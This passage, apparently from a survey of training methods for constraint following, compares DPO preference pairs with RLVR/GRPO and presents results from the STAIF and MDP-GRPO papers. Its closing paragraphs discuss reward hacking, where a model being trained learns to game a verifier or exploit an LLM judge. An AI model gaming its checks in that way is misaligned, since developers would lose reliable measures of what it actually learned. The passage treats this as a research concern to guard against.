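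| Verifier | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Programs for hard, QwQ for soft constraints | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Programs for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Programs, and Qwen2.5-72B instead of QwQ | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

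Training with rewards from programs alone made the model worse on CFBench, which has many soft constraints. Even on IFEval, which has no soft constraints, it worked less well than training with rewards from QwQ, which checked only soft constraints. The data had so few hard constraints that the programs probably gave the model too little to learn from. The choice of judge mattered more than in the experiments with pairs. Here the judge had to give one verdict on all the soft constraints, which is hard without reasoning.

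Peng and colleagues point out that their model beats the final Tülu 3, which started from the same SFT model and trained on a large set of preference pairs. Their model leads on IFEval (84.5% to 79.7%) and SysBench (54.7% to 48.9%), ties on CFBench and trails on FollowBench. But Tülu 3's pairs covered many skills besides constraints, and its training ended with RLVR, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rewards instead of pairs. Their comparisons with Crab, Conifer and UltraIF, which were trained with DPO, are even less informative because those models have different starting points.

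General quality did not fall much. One student's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, and a second student's fell only from 16.6% to 15.5%. The judge's attention to content and style may have helped, but the first student started with a very low score. The skill transferred poorly to unfamiliar hard constraints. *STAIF* reports that the model scored 23.5% on IFBench, compared with 22.1% before training.

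### Soft constraints by preference, hard ones by reward

*STAIF* first trains on preferences about soft constraints, then uses GRPO, where the reward is the share of hard constraints met. Its 31,088 training prompts are 70% Chinese and 30% English, and 47% of their constraints are soft.

Each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, all written by GPT-4.1 or Doubao 1.8. For the rejected answers, the writing model saw a prompt without half of the soft constraints, without any of them, or with all of them reversed. The loss is

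$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\beta\Delta_+}}{e^{\beta\Delta_+}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{\beta\Delta_i}}$$

where Δ<sub>+</sub> is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training and Δ<sub>i</sub> is the same for rejected answer *i*. With one rejected answer, this is the DPO loss. At the start all four terms are equal, so the chosen answer gets an upward push of 0.75β and each rejected answer a downward push of 0.25β. As training continues, the downward push concentrates on whichever rejected answer has lost least. That will often be the one that omits only half of the soft constraints, since it is closest to the chosen answer.

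The table shows whole-prompt accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with strict scoring on the first two tests. "All constraints" means the method treated hard and soft constraints alike.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 24.4% | 44% |
| First stage only | 79.4% | 38.4% | 46% |
| Second stage only | 80.2% | 37.8% | 45% |
| Both stages, one rejected answer | 85.0% | 42.2% | 46% |
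| Both stages, three rejected answers | 87.0% | 44.2% | 51% |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1% | 36.9% | not reported |
| RLVR on all constraints | 81.6% | 41.3% | not reported |
| DPO, then RLVR, on all constraints | 84.5% | 41.1% | not reported |

Combining preferences with rewards clearly helps, but the evidence for separating the constraints is weaker. The full method beats DPO followed by RLVR on all constraints by 2.5 and 3.1 points, but with only one rejected answer, its lead falls to 0.5 and 1.1 points. If that baseline also used one rejected answer, most of the apparent benefit of separation came from the extra rejected answers.

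The first stage also helped with more than the soft constraints it was designed for. It raised accuracy by 10 points on IFEval, which tests only hard constraints. The chosen answers had to pass the hard checks too, so the student could learn to meet hard constraints from them. All the results come from single runs, and the developers picked the best checkpoint by its IFEval score, which inflates the reported IFEval results.

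They did not test the reverse order, with rewards first. Other experiments suggest that RLVR works better on a model that has already had other training. In Pyatkin's experiment, GRPO gave better results when the model had already been trained with general DPO. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR alone with SFT followed by RLVR, on prompts whose constraints require reasoning to work out. Qwen3-8B's whole-prompt accuracy on SysBench rose from 66.5% to 71.5% with RLVR alone, 75.6% with SFT alone and 79.1% with both. Neither result rules out adding a preference stage after RLVR.

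### When group scoring breaks down

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, describe three weaknesses of GRPO that appear when the reward can take only a few values. Four groups of notices, with five constraints per notice, illustrate all three weaknesses.

| Constraints met by the four notices | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
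| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes a lead of one constraint count as much as a lead of five. Subtracting the mean hides whether the model satisfies nearly all the constraints or almost none. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, even if each one misses a different constraint. Selecting pairs by total reward also ignores which constraints each response misses.

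Their method, MDP-GRPO, adds a second advantage that compares the reward with a fixed midpoint of one half:

$$\delta_i=2\sqrt{n}\,(r_i-0.5)$$

where *n* is the number of constraints. For the last row, δ is 1.34 for every notice, so the group contributes to training again. However, it now makes all four notices more likely, although each misses a constraint. A bounding function limits large advantages of both kinds and gives negative ones more weight, and the method then mixes them, with 80% of the weight on GRPO's. It also samples a group's answers at different temperatures, from cautious to more random, so that they differ more often.

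The gains over GRPO varied by model and benchmark. With Gemma-2-2B and eight answers per prompt, whole-prompt accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.1% on IFEval and from 53.2% to 57.4% on FollowBench. Llama-3.2-3B improved by 1.3 points on IFEval and 0.2 points on FollowBench. Versions with only some of the changes often did better than the full method. Plain GRPO accounted for most of the progress on IFEval, where Gemma had started at 45.1%.

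### Choosing between them

Pairs are easier to reuse. A developer can sample and check the answers once, then train several students or try several settings on the same data. RLVR needs new answers and new checks at every step. In Peng's setup, the judge occupied eight H800 processors and took about 180 seconds per batch, about 80% of the training time. A smaller judge trained to imitate QwQ needed one processor and 120 seconds, but lowered the student's IFEval accuracy from 84.5% to 80.0%. The difference in computation shrinks if programs can check everything. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, for example, trained on 3,000 prompts with a single A100. Making pairs can also take substantial resources, as the grading for checklist feedback shows.

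RLVR needs a verifier, but preference pairs can be built without one, either by removing a constraint from the instruction or by taking answers from two models of different strength. Pairs therefore suit constraints that are hard to check. If a reliable program can check the constraints, pairs make poor use of it when their answers come from other models and stay fixed during training. RLVR, or DPO on answers newly sampled from the model being trained, is then the better choice.

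The argument for using pairs with soft constraints is that it is easier to say which of two notices is friendlier than to decide whether one is friendly enough. However, Peng's CFBench scores indicate that a capable judge can make the second decision well enough for training, which supports using rewards. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on soft constraints with the same student, prompts and judge. Peng and colleagues noticed that the reward grew faster when QwQ checked every constraint, possibly because a judge is easier to exploit than a program.

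The strongest reason for caution with RLVR is that the student may learn to game the checks. A wrong verdict in a fixed set of pairs does limited damage, and the developer can look for it before training starts. In RLVR, the student keeps producing new answers, and training makes any that wrongly pass the verifier more likely. Defenders of RLVR can reply that the same search also finds good answers that no dataset contains, and that a second reward for quality limits the harm. So far, however, adding such a reward has removed a large part of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.
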